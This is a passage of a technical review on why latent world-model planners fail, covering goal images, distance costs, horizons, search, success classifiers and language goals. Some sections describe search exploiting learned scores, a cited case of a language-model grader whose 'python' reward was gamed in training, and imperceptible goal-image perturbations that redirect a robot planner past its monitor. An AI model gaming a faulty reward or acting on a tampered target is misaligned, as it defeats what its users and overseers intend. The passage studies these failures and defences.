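The rows for another reset are the closest these experiments come to testing a goal photograph from another day. Extending the rollout raised success by 21 points with a goal image from the same episode, but by only 7 with one from another reset, where seven tasks improved and five got worse. Because objects could be in different places after a reset, the goal image could show the wrong positions as well as look unfamiliar. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much harm irrelevant visual differences would do by themselves.

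On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues also compared the simulator with the learned model at two rollout lengths. With five-step rollouts, the simulator succeeded in 4% of episodes, against 17% for the learned model. With 20-step rollouts and the same number of candidates, the simulator succeeded in 55%, against 37%. The simulator's predictions are perfect, so it probably did worse with short rollouts because its distance measure was a poorer guide than latent distance when the target was out of reach.

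Learning the distance may not help here. Alrasheed and colleagues report that cosine distance did at least as well as scoring networks trained on demonstrations. Learned distances have produced large gains mainly in navigation tasks.

### Comparing predicted and real outcomes

Plans can also be tested one at a time. After the robot executes a plan, the encoder can process the real final frame, and that frame's latent goal cost can be compared with the cost the planner predicted.

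Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, did this for failed LeWorldModel plans on OGBench-Cube. They returned the simulator to the moment of the decision and executed another plan that CEM had considered:

| Case | Plan | Outcome | Predicted cost | Cost of real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Cube 10.0 cm from the goal | – | 207 |
| A | Alternative | Cube 1.5 cm from the goal | – | 345 |
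| B | Original | Failure | 2.9 | 227 |
| B | Alternative | Success | 55 | 81 |

In case B, the cost ranks the real outcomes correctly but the predicted outcomes incorrectly, so the predictor is at fault. It predicted that the failed plan would almost reach the goal.

In case A, even the real outcomes are in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, but the plain distance could be responsible, as it was in TwoRoom. If a probe could read the cube's position correctly from both final frames, that would suggest the distance is at fault, but Zeng and colleagues do not report such a test.

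In another failed attempt, they had altered the appearance of the images without moving anything. The robot succeeded when they restored the original current frame and goal image for just the first planning call. This case shows that appearance can affect planning, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between goal and scene caused the failure, because both images changed together. All three cases are selected examples from one trained model, so they cannot show how common each fault is.

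Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, made the comparison on a larger scale. For each of 64 starting states per task, they executed 300 plans proposed by LeWorldModel's search and measured how well the cost ranked them by their true distance from the goal. On Reacher, the rank correlation was 0.46 when the cost was computed on predicted outcomes and 0.98 when it was computed on real ones, using a goal image from the same renderer as the outcomes. On Push-T, it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On OGBench-Cube, it was close to zero in both cases, both for LeWorldModel and for four other world models, including DINO-WM.

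Bad predictions therefore explain most of the ranking errors on Reacher and many of those on Push-T. On OGBench-Cube, better predictions alone would not help, because the cost cannot correctly rank even the real outcomes. That agrees with case A. However, plans from the end of a CEM search resemble one another and already have low predicted costs, so ranking them is harder than ranking random plans.

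Min and colleagues also show that the size of the prediction error can mislead. Most of the error was usually shared by all the candidates, and shared error may not change their ranking. In 6 of 16 combinations of model and task, correcting only the error that differed between candidates improved the ranking more than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. Singh's finding that the predictor's error stayed small is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment that changed the cost.

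None of these comparisons tests whether the search missed a better plan. To find out, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, took tasks with a known solution and computed that solution's predicted cost. If it was lower than the cost of every recorded plan from CEM, they counted a search failure. They used DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, the models that Terver and colleagues had released:

| Task and model | Failures | Search failures |
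|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

On Meta-World, planning failed because of the predictions. The objective ranks a randomly chosen successful plan above a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time when it is computed on their real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when it is computed on predicted outcomes. A search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World they went from 45 to 43 out of 112.

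Alrasheed and colleagues found that planning in Meta-World failed even with perfect predictions. Their result differs from this one because Jia and colleagues built short tasks whose goals a single plan could reach. On the standard tasks, where the goal lies far beyond the end of the plan, both groups agree that the cost cannot rank plans by what matters.

The horizon also explains why a wall can cause two kinds of failure. In the Wall task, the horizon is long enough for a plan to go through the door and end at the goal. Such a plan usually has a lower cost than the alternatives, but CEM often fails to find it. With a shorter horizon, the cost itself can cause the failure, as in DotWall.

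The cause of planning failure can change with the model even when the task stays the same. Jia and colleagues tested DINO-WM on a set of Push-T tasks after reducing the numerical precision of its predictor. Scoring errors caused 22% of failures at full precision and 91% at four bits.

*IMWM* (2026) replaced the predictor with the true dynamics but kept LeWorldModel-style scoring and search. Planning barely improved on one of two tasks and got worse on the other. The paper attributes this to the search, but the latent cost also stayed the same, so this experiment alone cannot rule it out as the cause.

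### A wrong target, a wrong distance or too short a horizon

The objective can fail in three ways. The goal embedding can include details that success does not require, such as a timer reading, so the target is wrong. The distance can rank states badly even when the target is right. The horizon can be too short, so the rollout ends before good plans score better than bad ones.

The distance and the horizon depend on each other. If $d^*(s,g)$ is again the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$, actions have predictable results and the goal is at least $H$ steps away, then

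$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} d^*(s_H, g) = d^*(s_0, g) - H$$

If the planner's cost is the true number of steps remaining to the goal, the best $H$-step plan is the beginning of a shortest route, so a short horizon does no harm. If the rollout can reach the goal, the cost mainly has to detect when the goal has been reached, and a plain distance may be good enough.

Singh improved the distance without changing the short horizon, while Alrasheed and colleagues kept a plain distance and either extended the rollout or moved the target closer. Both approaches worked, so their diagnoses are compatible.

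Changing the encoder can also fix a wrong distance. PhyLatent keeps LeWorldModel's planner and squared distance but trains the encoder and predictor with extra losses, including one that uses the true physical state. On TwoRoom, PhyLatent's lead over LeWorldModel grew from 2 points for goals 10 steps away to 31 points for goals 75 steps away. Whether we blame the encoder or the cost therefore depends partly on which one we choose to change.

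| Study | Wrong target | Wrong distance | Too short a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Not tested | Tested | Kept the same |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Goal images with moved objects | Compared a few scores | Tested |
| Zeng and colleagues | Not tested separately | One case, not separated from the encoder | Not tested |

None of the three tested whether an irrelevant difference between the goal image and the scene makes planning fail. In Singh's distance measurements, the images seem to have differed only in the dot's position, so a timer or a bystander cannot explain the levelling-off. The decoded-position cost would remove such details if they were present, but its success in TwoRoom is not evidence that they make planning fail.

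*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) comes closer to isolating the target. It keeps the embedding frozen, measures distance only along selected directions and reports better planning. But leaving out directions can correct a poor distance measure as well as a wrong target. Hara and Suzuki's loss and ConfigWM also fail to isolate the target, because both change what the model learns.

### An experiment on nuisance state

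A suitable experiment would change only the irrelevant part of the goal image. Push-T with a visible clock would work:

1. Train a world model on recordings in which the clock starts at random readings, so that the reading does not reveal where the block is. Then freeze the model.
2. For each start, choose a finished state that one plan can reach. Render two goal images of this state, one with the clock reading at the end of the plan and one with a different reading from the training range.
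3. Execute the same 300 plans from each start, including a known solution.
4. Rank the plans by their latent goal cost, using each goal image with both the real and the predicted outcomes.
5. Run the full planner with each goal image and the same random seeds.

Let $\rho$ be the rank correlation between the cost and the true distance from the finished state. The harm from the clock mismatch is

$$D = \rho_{\text{matching clock}} - \rho_{\text{different clock}}$$

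computed once with real outcomes and once with predicted ones. If both values are near zero, the mismatch adds almost the same amount to every plan and does little harm. A positive value with real outcomes would mean that the encoder mixes the clock with the position of the disc or the block. If $D$ is positive only with predicted outcomes, the predictor is making different clock errors for different plans.

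Steps 3 and 4 keep search out of the comparison, and choosing a goal that a single plan can reach avoids the horizon problem. Another test could replace the single goal image with images of the same finished state at every clock reading, then score each plan by its distance to the nearest of these images. If this restored performance, planning probably failed because the single image was the wrong target.

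The clock could also hurt planning by using some of the embedding's capacity. This effect would be the same with both goal images, so $D$ would not measure it. Comparing the matching-clock results with those of a model trained without a clock would estimate this effect.

A second version should use a nuisance that responds to the agent, as Mario's enemies and animation do. A coloured dot that follows the disc would work. A mismatch could then change the ranking even if the encoder kept the dot separate and the predictor made no errors.

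## Which objectives can be fooled?

Rare mistakes in a learned score matter more in planning than in an ordinary test. When a success classifier is tested on a fixed set of images, one mistake in a hundred hardly matters. But a planner compares thousands of action sequences and keeps the ones with the best scores, so if one sequence in a hundred scores well by mistake, the search will probably find it.

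Jia and colleagues estimate the size of this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. They write the planner's cost for plan $a$ as the cost of its real outcome plus an error:

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

Suppose that a planner minimizes an objective over $N$ plans that are about equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The plan with the lowest estimate then looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. If every plan has a true value of 10 and σ is 1, the lowest of 9,000 estimates will be about 6. CEM resamples around the plans with the lowest estimates, so its candidates are not independent and the formula is only a guide.

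In one Meta-World experiment, using the world model to choose actions reduced the number of tasks solved. The experiment retrieved recorded action sequences whose start and end resembled the current task. Executing the average of the 30 nearest sequences, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among the retrieved sequences solved at most 87.

We can distinguish three kinds of error. The first is a mistake on ordinary inputs, such as taking a bowl for a cup in a dim photograph. The second is an error that the planner finds by searching for high scores, which may be too rare to appear in any test set. The third occurs when somebody alters the target, for example by editing the goal image. The planner can then work as designed and still carry out the wrong task.

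Search can exploit an error in an objective only if it can reach inputs that trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used to train language models, describes a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training with this grader reduced the share of correct first answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of mistake occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A latent planner can reach more errors than a robot can because it scores predicted outcomes, and a faulty predictor may return an embedding of success for actions that achieve nothing.

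### When more planning makes the plan worse

A goal-image cost is open to this kind of error too. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested released world models by executing CEM's current plan after every round of the search. With DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost fell throughout.

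They then counted the problems that CEM had solved at some round, and the share of these that its final plan failed:

| World model and task | Solved at some round | Failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 122 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 137 | 47% |
| LeWorldModel, OGBench-Cube | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 104 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 178 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 165 | 7% |
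| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 50 | 0% |

The highest rate comes largely from a fault in the data. In the released Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both scales, its validation loss looked normal, and CEM found oversized actions that exploited the contradiction. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the rate from 52% to 5%. But LeWorldModel's rates show that exploitation isn't limited to this dataset.

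The predicted outcome gave almost no warning that a plan would fail. On Wall, the predicted cost ranked a plan that still worked above one that had stopped working in 51% of comparisons, which is close to chance. In all but one case, the predicted end of a failing plan was as close to the training data as a real frame is. A check for predictions far from the training data would therefore miss nearly all of these failures.

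Tian, Wen and Li instead check whether the prediction agrees with the actions. A small network takes two consecutive predicted embeddings and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner adds a penalty when this estimate differs from the planned sum. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on OGBench-Cube. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a problem they had already solved, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%.

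Replanning also protects against bad plans. The released Wall evaluation stops each search after 10 rounds and then replans. After two plans, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On OGBench-Cube with replanning, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. Short searches and frequent observation can therefore hide the problem in one task but not in another.

### How a success classifier goes wrong under search

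A goal classifier adds another learned function that search can exploit. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cups on a shelf and cups left on a table may learn that an empty table means success. It will pass a test on similar photographs, but a robot that maximizes its output can knock the cup onto the floor. Thresholding the probability, as Xie and colleagues did, removes weak false positives but not confident ones.

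Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, address this with a method called VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier as the robot learns. The person supplies only examples of success. Each round then has three steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The classifier learns to separate the success examples from these visited states, which count as negatives.
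3. The policy learns to reach states that the updated classifier scores highly.

If the robot fools the classifier with an empty table, images of empty tables become negatives in the next round of training. The classifier then scores them lower, so the robot no longer gains by producing them.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same success examples and on states visited by a random policy. They also trained a policy on the true reward, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials, for the version of each method whose objective is to succeed at least once per episode.

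| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Robot arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 m from its goal, and with the fixed classifier it finished further away, on average. VICE did better than the true reward on the last two tasks, probably because its score changes gradually and can guide a robot that has not yet reached the goal region. The results are therefore hard to read as a measure of exploitation, because VICE both removes false successes and gives better guidance, and the final distances don't show how much each contributes. The experiments also used far more examples than the five images that Xie and colleagues needed for a new task.

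### What VICE costs

The visited states include real successes, and VICE labels those as negatives too. Suppose each round of training uses 100 success examples and 100 visited states, and all real successes look alike. If one visited state is a success, the classifier sees 101 pictures of success, 100 of them labelled correctly, and an accurate classifier gives a probability of 0.99. With 50 successes among the visited states it gives 100/150, or 0.67, and with 100 it gives 0.5. In general, the ideal output is

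$$D(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + \pi(s)}$$

where $p_E(s)$ is how often state $s$ appears among the examples and $\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits it.

An output of 0.5 is still well above the zero given to an exposed trick, so the classifier still ranks success higher. But a fixed success threshold no longer works, because a robot that stops when the probability exceeds 0.6 would no longer recognize success once it succeeded reliably. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by building the policy's action probabilities into the classifier's formula, so that the part representing success need not fall when the policy succeeds more often.

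Successes that the examples don't cover are a more serious problem. If every example shows a cup on the low shelf and the robot uses the high shelf, the high shelf appears in the classifier's training data only as a negative. Similarly, if a timer shows one reading in all the examples and other readings in the visited states, the classifier can separate the two groups by the timer alone. VICE therefore needs examples in which irrelevant details vary about as much as they do in the robot's own experience.

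Applying VICE to a planner would also require deciding which states to add as negatives. Adding the final frames of executed plans would cover real situations that fool the classifier, but not the predicted embeddings that fool it during the search, many of which no real frame would produce. Adding predicted embeddings would cover those, but it would also label correct predictions of success as failures.

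### Later robot systems and general reward models

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, includes VICE as an option, but the paper's experiments used fixed classifiers for routing a cable and moving an object between bins, and a reward computed from the robot's state for inserting a circuit-board component. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. A fixed classifier can evidently be good enough for a narrow task, at least when training is short and starts from 20 human demonstrations that keep the robot close to real successes.

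General reward models must score many tasks from video and a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026) introduces one such model and reports that an earlier one, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then found a similar weakness in Robometer.

In one experiment, a simulated robot was trained to open the middle one of several drawers. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's score raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

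The reward model ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Across all failures the figure was 85%, because most of them barely moved any drawer and were easy to reject. A developer who looked only at success or at this overall figure could have thought the model was working. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

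The growth of both outcomes follows from how this kind of training works. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one, the best policy reweights the original behaviour $\tau$ according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the overall average, and the size of the excess determines its relative growth rate. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The excesses are 0.32 and 0.29, so the two outcomes should grow at similar relative rates, as they did.

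The effect carried over to a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Luo, Xu and colleagues also tested a fix. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, then rendered and scored new images. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm and succeeded slightly more often than the Robometer policies. The fix requires a simulator that can move objects back.

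These experiments trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence about planners. CEM may be more vulnerable, because it has no penalty for leaving familiar behaviour and keeps only the top scorers. Its result therefore depends on which outcomes get the highest scores, not which have a good average. In one of the experimental setups, wrong-drawer failures scored highest, and strong optimization made them more common while success fell. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found little work on how far a robot can optimize a learned judge before the judge's score stops tracking the task.

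### Changing the goal image by a few brightness levels

With a goal image, an outsider can attack the target directly. *Spoofing the Latent State*, published in November 2026, tests this on LeWorldModel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the researchers changed each one by a few levels at most, which a person cannot see. The changes made the encoder register the Push-T block about 17 pixels from where it really was. The world model, the search and the live camera images stayed the same. Over 300 episodes, the results were:

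| Goal image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8 levels | 87.7% |
| Targeted change, up to 1 level | 79.0% |
| Targeted change, up to 2 levels | 62.0% |
| Targeted change, up to 4 levels | 32.3% |
| Targeted change, up to 8 levels | 21.3% |
| Picture that openly shows the wrong position | 18.3% |

With changes of up to 8 levels, the block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes, so the changes redirected the planner rather than just confusing it. Changes of up to 4 levels also lowered success from 86% to 38% on TwoRoom, from 61% to 30% on Reacher and from 70% to 54% on OGBench-Cube. The drop on OGBench-Cube is smaller partly because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of episodes.

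The formula for the latent goal cost explains why noise and a targeted change differ so much. If a change moves the goal embedding by $\delta$, the cost becomes

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g - \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 - 2\,\delta \cdot (\hat z_H - z_g) + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every plan. The middle term can change the ranking of plans only when $\delta$ points along a direction in which the plans differ. Random noise moved the embedding by less than half a unit in any direction, but to register the block in a false position, the embedding has to move 7 to 18 units in a direction that matters to the task.

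LeWorldModel's built-in monitor cannot detect an altered goal image, because it compares each predicted embedding with the next observed one and the model never predicts the goal image. *Spoofing the Latent State* tests no new defence, but it suggests smoothing the input, checking the goal image against the first camera frame, or training the encoder on altered images. It also warns that attackers who know about a detector can often evade it. The attack assumes that the attacker has access to the encoder's weights, which are public, and to the digital image file. The paper does not test the attack with physical objects in front of a camera.

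The same study also accidentally tested an irrelevant mismatch. On Reacher, the researchers drew some goal images with their own renderer, which shifted the checkerboard floor pattern slightly. The arm's pose was correct, but success fell from 56% to 27% over 150 episodes. The shifted floor pattern moved the goal embedding further than a 23-degree turn of the arm did.

By the formula above, the floor must have moved the embedding along directions in which the plans also differ, because otherwise the ranking would not have changed. This is direct evidence that something irrelevant can make a goal image fail, even without an attacker. It doesn't show whether a timer would have the same effect, because the training recordings apparently always showed the floor pattern in one position, while a timer would show many readings during training.

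### What a fair comparison would need

A single goal image gives the planner no classifier to exploit, but the planner can still exploit errors in the encoder and predictor, which are also learned. A squared distance is close to zero only when all 192 of LeWorldModel's coordinates nearly match the goal. By contrast, a linear classifier's score can keep rising as the embedding moves in one direction, whatever the other coordinates do, so the classifier can accept more embeddings that no real success would produce. This risk extends to other learned scores, such as Singh's learned temporal distance, which became less accurate on predicted embeddings.

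A strict target does not help when the predictor is wrong. On Wall, failing plans had predicted endings that matched the goal well. A classifier has no goal image for an attacker to alter, but the attacker could still change its success examples or the live camera images. In Push-T, changing only the camera images by up to 4 levels lowered success to 35%, and a classifier that used the same encoder would receive the same false embeddings.

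These results come from different models, tasks and amounts of search, so they can't show which objective is safer. Wan and colleagues note that robotics has no shared benchmark that compares how easily different judges can be exploited on the same candidates. A like-for-like test would keep the encoder, predictor, starting states and success images the same, and change only the objective. It could compare the distance to one image, the distance to the nearest of several, a fixed classifier and a classifier retrained in the manner of VICE. The measurements would separate the causes of failure:

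| Cause | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Honest error | How well each objective ranks the real outcomes of randomly chosen plans |
| Error found by search | True success after 1, 10, 30 and 60 rounds of CEM |
| Altered target | True success after equally small changes to the goal image or the success examples, with random noise as a control |

When a plan fails after a long search, scoring both the predicted final frame and the real one, as Zeng and colleagues did, would show whether the score or the predictor caused the failure. The comparison should count wrong choices rather than average the errors, because Nair and colleagues' theorem implies that many errors on bad plans are harmless.

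The test should also judge success from the simulator's state, using a definition chosen independently of the objectives. If only states that match the goal image counted as success, valid alternatives accepted by the classifier would be scored as failures. If any free shelf counted, the single image would be tested on a task it cannot fully specify. Running both versions would show how much of any difference between the objectives comes from exploitation and how much from the goals they can represent.

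## What must a person supply besides a goal image?

The Mario developer thought that a goal classifier or a learned value function could fix the objective, but that the system would then no longer be reward-free. The same objection applies to goal sets and lists of relevant features, which also require more information from a person than a single goal image does. But the planner sometimes needs that information, because the same image can represent different tasks.

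### Two tasks with the same goal image

Suppose a game has a flag to reach and a switch that stops the clock. The goal image shows Mario at the flag with the clock at 300. One user means "reach the flag" by this picture, and another means "stop the clock at 300". The planner derives its cost function from the goal image $o_g$ and a set of unlabelled recordings $D$ by some procedure $F$:

$$C = F(o_g, D)$$

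Both users supply the same $o_g$, and $D$ is the same too, so they get the same cost function and the same ranking of plans. Suppose the planner can find only these two plans:

| Plan | Where Mario ends up | Clock | "Reach the flag" | "Stop the clock at 300" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the flag | 250 | Success | Failure |
| B | Two units short | 300 | Failure | Success |

The first user needs A to rank above B, and the second needs the opposite. A better encoder or a learned temporal distance changes $F$ but not its inputs, so neither can satisfy both users. More recordings don't help either, because they show what can happen in the game, not what anybody wants.

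A designer can build an assumption into $F$, for example that tasks concern only what the agent can influence. That would exclude an ordinary clock, but not this one, because the agent can stop it. A pretrained encoder has a similar effect if its features respond more strongly to Mario's position than to the clock's digits. An assumption that is right for most tasks is useful, but it will still be wrong for a user whose task is unusual.

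### When the ambiguity does no harm

Both users would count the pictured state as success, so a planner that can reach it exactly completes both tasks without knowing which one the user meant. The ambiguity matters only when the planner must accept a larger difference in one feature to reduce the difference in another.

Suppose the cost gives position a weight $w_p$ and the clock a weight $w_c$:

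$$C = w_p(\Delta p)^2 + w_c(\Delta c)^2$$

The objective value is $2{,}500\,w_c$ for plan A and $4\,w_p$ for plan B. The planner minimizes this value, so it prefers A only if $w_p$ is more than 625 times $w_c$. The goal image gives the target values but not the weights. A third plan that reached the flag with the clock at 300 would have an objective value of zero under any weights.

Most of the evaluations described so far take the goal image from the same recording as the start, so the exact state is usually reachable. High success rates on these tests therefore don't contradict the ambiguity argument. The problem is more likely to appear when the goal image comes from another day or shows a clock time that has already passed.

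A person may need to add only a little information to a goal image. If a system can already separate ten features, the user only has to say whether each one matters, and those ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possible tasks for the same image. Most of the work is in training the system to recognise the features, which its builders can do before anyone sets a task.

### Supervision before and after the task is known

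A person can supply information while the world model or objective is training, or when setting a task. The objection about reward-free planning treats these two kinds of supervision as one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines "reward-free" by this difference in timing. An agent first explores without any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from the data it has already collected.

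Jin and colleagues prove that one dataset can serve any number of reward functions chosen afterwards, but collecting it takes more exploration. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, the number of episodes grows roughly as

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ with a known reward}, \qquad \text{and at least as}\ \ \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ without one}$$

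The extra factor is the number of states. These results are for environments with a finite list of states, not camera images, so the formula doesn't predict how many recordings a latent world model needs.

By this definition, a world model is still reward-free if the planner's classifier is added after the world model has been trained. Hara and Suzuki's additional loss instead trains the world model itself on task-relevant quantities. If a later task depends on a quantity they did not supervise, the world model may need retraining.

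### An encoder that lost the objects

A sentence is a natural way to specify which features matter. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) wanted to use LeWorldModel to plan from sentences. Push-T has only one block and one target, so there is no choice for a sentence to specify. They so built SLIM, a simulated task in which a disc pushes one of several small objects to one of two coloured zones. Each scene has a goal image and a sentence, such as an instruction to push the purple object to the blue zone.

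Before language could be tested, LeWorldModel proved unable to plan in SLIM even with goal images. It solved 3 of 1,200 trials, although the same kind of model solved 98% on Push-T. A probe located the disc no better than always guessing its average position would.

Strohm and colleagues attribute this to how little of the image changes in response to actions. Random actions changed 0.37% of the frame per predictor step in SLIM and 0.64% in Push-T. Over 25 environment steps, they moved a SLIM object by about 1 pixel and the Push-T block by 27. An encoder that ignores the disc and the objects therefore has only a slightly larger prediction error, and SIGReg does not specify what the embedding should contain.

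The repair is an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network $h$ looks at two consecutive embeddings and estimates the action $a_t$ that led from one to the other:

$$\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert h(z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The first term uses embeddings of real frames, so the encoder must keep the information that reveals the action. The second replaces the later embedding with the predicted one and trains the predictor but not the encoder. After training, the researchers discard $h$. The recordings already contain the actions, so a person doesn't need to supply labels for this repair.

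| Version | Success on SLIM |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.3% |
| With both terms | 34.8% |
| With the first term only | 29.8% |
| With the second term only | 1.0% |
| With both terms, but actions shuffled between examples | 0.2% |

The shuffled version has the same extra network and computation, so the gain must come from the information about actions. Most of the gain comes from the first term, which changes the encoder. The repaired model solved 99% of the navigation scenes, where the disc only has to reach a zone. It solved 16% of the hard pushing scenes, while a policy that ignored the goal solved none of them.

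In another test, Strohm and colleagues doubled the objects' radius, and the original model still failed. When they made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster, so that 1.65% of the frame changed per step, the original model solved 53% of trials without the repair. Object size therefore mattered less than how much of the frame the actions changed.

An embedding that reveals the action is not always good for planning. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compares two inverse-dynamics losses. Probes could read the actions about equally well after training with either loss, but one led to lower planning success on Push-T. These losses also wouldn't remove a clock from the embedding. A clock that runs by itself contains no information about the action, so the inverse-dynamics losses give the encoder no reason to keep it, but the prediction loss still might.

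### Planning from sentences

After the world model was repaired and frozen, Strohm and colleagues trained another network, the language head, to turn the current frame and a sentence into a goal embedding. The planner uses this embedding in place of the one from a goal image. The head was trained on 40,000 simulated scenes, each drawn at six moments of a push, with a sentence for each stage. From each picture, it learned to predict the embedding of the next stage.

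They then compared sentences with pictures on the same 400 trials. In the rows with stages, the planner gets three targets in turn during a push: the disc behind the object, the object halfway to the zone, and the object in the zone. The last column also includes a group of very hard scenes, of which no version solved more than about 1%.

| What the planner receives | Navigation | Medium pushes | Hard pushes | All scenes |
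|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 98% | 27% | 16% | 35% |
| Goal sentence | 84% | 4% | 4% | 23% |
| Stage images | 99% | 62% | 55% | 54% |
| Stage sentences | 82% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Stage sentences with unfamiliar nouns | 74% | 9% | 6% | 22% |

Stage sentences did about as well as a goal image, but they also contain advice about how to push. When sentences and pictures gave the same stages, pictures did better. Sentences are easier to supply than pictures of every stage, but this head loses some of the precision. It also depends on familiar vocabulary for pushing, as the last row shows.

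The head does use the content of the sentence. When the researchers swapped the two zones in the navigation scenes, putting the wrong one where the target usually stood, the disc ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes and reached it in 84% of them.

Strohm and colleagues point out that a sentence describes a set of successful states. The head, however, has to produce a single embedding, and the planner compares every coordinate with it, including those the sentence doesn't specify. The head can copy the surroundings from the current frame, which should avoid many of the mismatches that a photograph from another day would cause. But its training loss is mainly a squared error, which favours an average when several different outcomes fit the sentence. That average may not be a success, as in the earlier example of cups on two shelves.

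*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, which uses one network to predict both the results of actions and, from a sentence, five subgoal embeddings. It learned the dynamics from 50,000 recorded transitions and the subgoals from 10,000 expert demonstrations labelled with language, without using the experts' actions. The planner scores how close a rollout comes to each subgoal at any step, so the rollout can pass through one subgoal on the way to the next.

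On TwoRoom, LAGO succeeded at every distance tested, while LeWorldModel with a goal image never succeeded at the three longest. Language is probably not the main reason for the difference, because DINO-WM also succeeded every time when the researchers gave it subgoal images along the shortest path. On this task, unlike in SLIM, subgoals predicted from sentences worked as well as subgoal images.

### Predicting the next subgoal without a goal image

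Demonstrations can also define the task without any sentence. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, add a second predictor, the latent planner $G$, to a frozen LeWorldModel. It receives the embedding of the current frame and predicts what the embedding should be 25 steps later in a successful attempt:

$$\hat z_{t+25} = G(z_t)$$

CEM then searches for actions that lead to this embedding. The agent executes them, observes the result and uses $G$ to predict the next subgoal. One version of $G$ makes a single prediction and can also use earlier subgoals. The other uses diffusion to refine random noise step by step into a prediction.

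Masip and colleagues trained $G$ on 8,318 successful Push-T demonstrations, without action labels. They tested each planner on 256 episodes and counted success when the block reached its target position and angle:

| Planner | Starts 25 steps before success | Starts 75 steps before success | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with a goal image | 94.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| FF-JEPA, single prediction | 77.0% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
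| FF-JEPA, diffusion | 96.1% | 91.8% | 82.4% |

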